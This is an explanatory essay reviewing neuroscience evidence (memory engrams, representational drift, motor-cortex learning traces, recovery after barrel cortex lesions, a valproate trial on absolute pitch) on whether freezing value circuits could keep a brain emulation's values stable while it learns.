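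Preserving a memory may depend on more than synaptic strength. Hoshiba and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team trained mice to fear a place, then gave them a drug that blocked the usual strengthening of synapses. The mice behaved as if they had forgotten, but they froze in fear when the researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during training. Some trace of the memory had survived without the strengthened synapses, though the mice could not recall it naturally. In *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory*, mice lost a memory when researchers activated a protein in the relevant hippocampal neurons on day 4, but partly or fully regained it by day 7. Testing behavior just after a change can therefore make the loss look greater than it is.

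How long synapses last also depends on the brain region. Neuroscience News' *Synapses Last as Long as the Memories They Hold* reports that spines in the mouse hippocampus last only weeks, about as long as a mouse remembers an event. *The mysteries of remote memory* describes spines becoming denser in the hippocampus for recent memories and in the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal lobe, for old ones. If an engineer froze the synapses that carry a newly learned value, the brain might later rely on others. Researchers still only partly understand why some spines outlast others, according to *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* (2026).

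### Changing activity behind unchanged behavior

Even when a behavior stays the same, the neural activity that goes with it can change gradually over days or weeks. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. Simple algebra shows how it is possible. Suppose that a behavior $b$ depends on the activities $x$ of many neurons through a fixed table of weights $M$:

$$b = Mx, \qquad b \text{ is unchanged if } M\,\Delta x = 0$$

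If $b$ is the sum of two neurons' activities, (2, 2) and (1, 3) both give $b = 4$. With 100 neurons and two output numbers, activity can change in at least 98 independent directions without affecting behavior.

Drift could make a frozen circuit less reliable. Suppose the activities move to (1, 2), so their sum falls to 3. A circuit that can still learn might bring its output back to 4 by raising its weight on the second neuron from 1 to 1.5, but a frozen one can't. If the brain normally keeps behavior stable by making many small corrections like this, blocking plasticity in a value circuit might cause the change it was meant to prevent. If drift mostly stays in directions that don't affect the circuit's output, freezing wouldn't cause this problem. We don't yet know how much brains rely on each.

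Learning can also change neural activity without changing a familiar behavior. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, using monkeys with a brain-computer interface that converts recorded neural activity into cursor movements through a fixed map. The monkeys used a familiar map, learned a new one and then went back to the familiar one. Their activity then suited the new map better than it had before they learned it, yet they controlled the cursor proficiently with the familiar map. Losey and colleagues found that most of the change was in directions that did not affect behavior.

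The two-neuron example shows how both can be true. If the familiar map adds the two activities and the new map uses only the second, a shift from (2, 2) to (1, 3) keeps the familiar output at 4 and raises the new one from 2 to 3. The change in the monkeys' neural activity differs from drift because it followed a particular learning experience and reflected what they had learned.

Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, found learning-related changes with real arm movements as well. They trained rhesus monkeys to reach while a force pushed the arm off course in some directions, and the neural activity before a reach changed along with the learned behavior.

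These results are encouraging for emulations that need to learn without losing their old behavior, but they are not evidence for freezing. In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the cursor study, one of the researchers explains that the brain doesn't have a separate neuron for each thing it learns, so it has to reuse the same ones. The old behavior survived because the changes avoided the directions it depended on. That is closer to limiting an update's effect, as elastic weight consolidation tries to do, than to fixing some circuits and leaving others free.

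The cursor task was also unusually simple. The researchers had written the map from neural activity to cursor movement, so they knew exactly which changes would move the cursor. Nobody has such a map for kindness or honesty, and these traits may depend on so many features of a situation that few directions of activity are free for new learning.

### Recovery after losing part of the cortex

Mice can regain some behaviors after losing a brain region they had used for them. In *Sensation, Movement and Learning in the Absence of Barrel Cortex* (2018), Hong, Lacefield and colleagues trained mice to detect an object with their whiskers and press a lever for water. In some tests, the researchers used light to temporarily switch off the barrel cortex, the area that receives touch signals from the whiskers. In others, they destroyed it permanently. Both at first impaired the mice's movement and sense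 of touch, so the mice detected the object less well.

The mice with permanent damage then recovered quickly, but only with practice, and an early return to the task helped. Mice that lost the barrel cortex before any training learned the task normally. Other structures must therefore be able to support the behavior, even though switching off the barrel cortex in a trained mouse disrupts it.

Recovery from damage to the barrel cortex depends on the task. In *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice* (2021), such damage hardly affected how eight mice stepped over obstacles in the dark. But in *Deficits in Behavioral Functions of Intact Barrel Cortex* (2018), the gaps that rats could cross after judging them with their whiskers were still 3 to 4 centimeters narrower a week after the damage than before it. *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics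 in freely-moving mice* (2025) found that mice needed an intact barrel cortex to learn and perform normally on a task that required telling openings of different widths apart. The region's role can also change during learning. In *Activity in Barrel Cortex Related to Trace Eyeblink Conditioning* (2023), some of its activity was necessary for animals to learn to blink after a touch to a whisker, but not to retain the response.

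This flexibility could help or hurt the proposal. If learning weakened one of the circuits behind a person's kindness, others might take over. But because the brain can produce a behavior without the circuit that used to produce it, keeping a value circuit intact doesn't guarantee that the person's choices will continue to depend on it. It also matters which behavior is rewarded. Hong and colleagues' mice got water for restoring their old behavior, whereas an emulation whose employer rewarded dishonesty would have a reason to abandon honesty.

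Compensation is not certain for values either. Koenigs and colleagues scanned their patients' brains in the chronic phase, well after the injuries, and the patients' social emotions were still severely impaired. Ordinary life had evidently not provided enough practice to restore them. The rodent and human findings involve very different functions as well as different species, and Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports that Hong's team warned against applying the rodent results directly to people.

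### Raising plasticity in adults

A few experiments have tried to restore childlike learning in adults. The best-known human trial concerns absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note without a reference note. People who have it usually began musical training before age six. In *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch*, Gervain, Vines and colleagues (2013) tested valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Valproate also inhibits an enzyme thought to limit plasticity after childhood. Drugs that inhibit this enzyme had helped adult mice recover from amblyopia, a disorder of visual development, and form new preferences for sounds.

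The trial enrolled 24 healthy men aged 18 to 27 with little or no musical training. Each took valproate or a placebo for two weeks, and in the second week watched short daily videos that paired six notes with people's names. The men then heard 18 piano tones and matched each to a name. Random guessing would average 3 correct answers. The 11 men on valproate with usable results averaged 5.09, and the 12 on placebo averaged 3.50.

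The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.02$) but small. The valproate group got 28% of the tones right, whereas people with absolute pitch typically get 70 to 99%. After a break, 18 of the men switched treatments and learned new pairs. This time the valproate group averaged 2.75 and the placebo group 3.33, no better than guessing. Gervain and colleagues suspect that the first set of names interfered with the second. The men's scores had no clear relation to how many training sessions they completed, and nobody tested how long the benefit lasted.

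There seems to be no published replication of the trial. Its starting assumption also looks weaker than it did in 2013, when Gervain and colleagues wrote that no adult was known to have acquired absolute pitch. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* (2019) reports success with intensive training and no drug, and notes that the gains in the valproate trial fell well short of the usual standard for absolute pitch. Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, also describe adults learning the skill. A better score on valproate may therefore mean that the drug helped with a task some adults can learn without it, not that it reopened a critical period.

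Gervain and colleagues checked mood, memory and attention before and after treatment and found no adverse effects. In the men who completed both halves of the trial, scores on a questionnaire about manic symptoms fell more with valproate than with placebo, as expected of a drug prescribed for mania. The trial did not measure personality or values, and two weeks of treatment and about ten minutes of training a day are a mild test compared with years of accelerated learning in an emulation.

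Valproate also reaches the whole brain, so the trial had nothing like a frozen value circuit. The mouse experiments with light came closer to targeting chosen synapses, but they shrank those synapses rather than holding them stable. No study in people or other animals appears to have blocked plasticity in one circuit, raised it in others and then measured values. An experiment in mice could use a stand-in for values, such as whether an animal still avoids harming a cage mate after learning a new task. A matched freeze would serve as the control.
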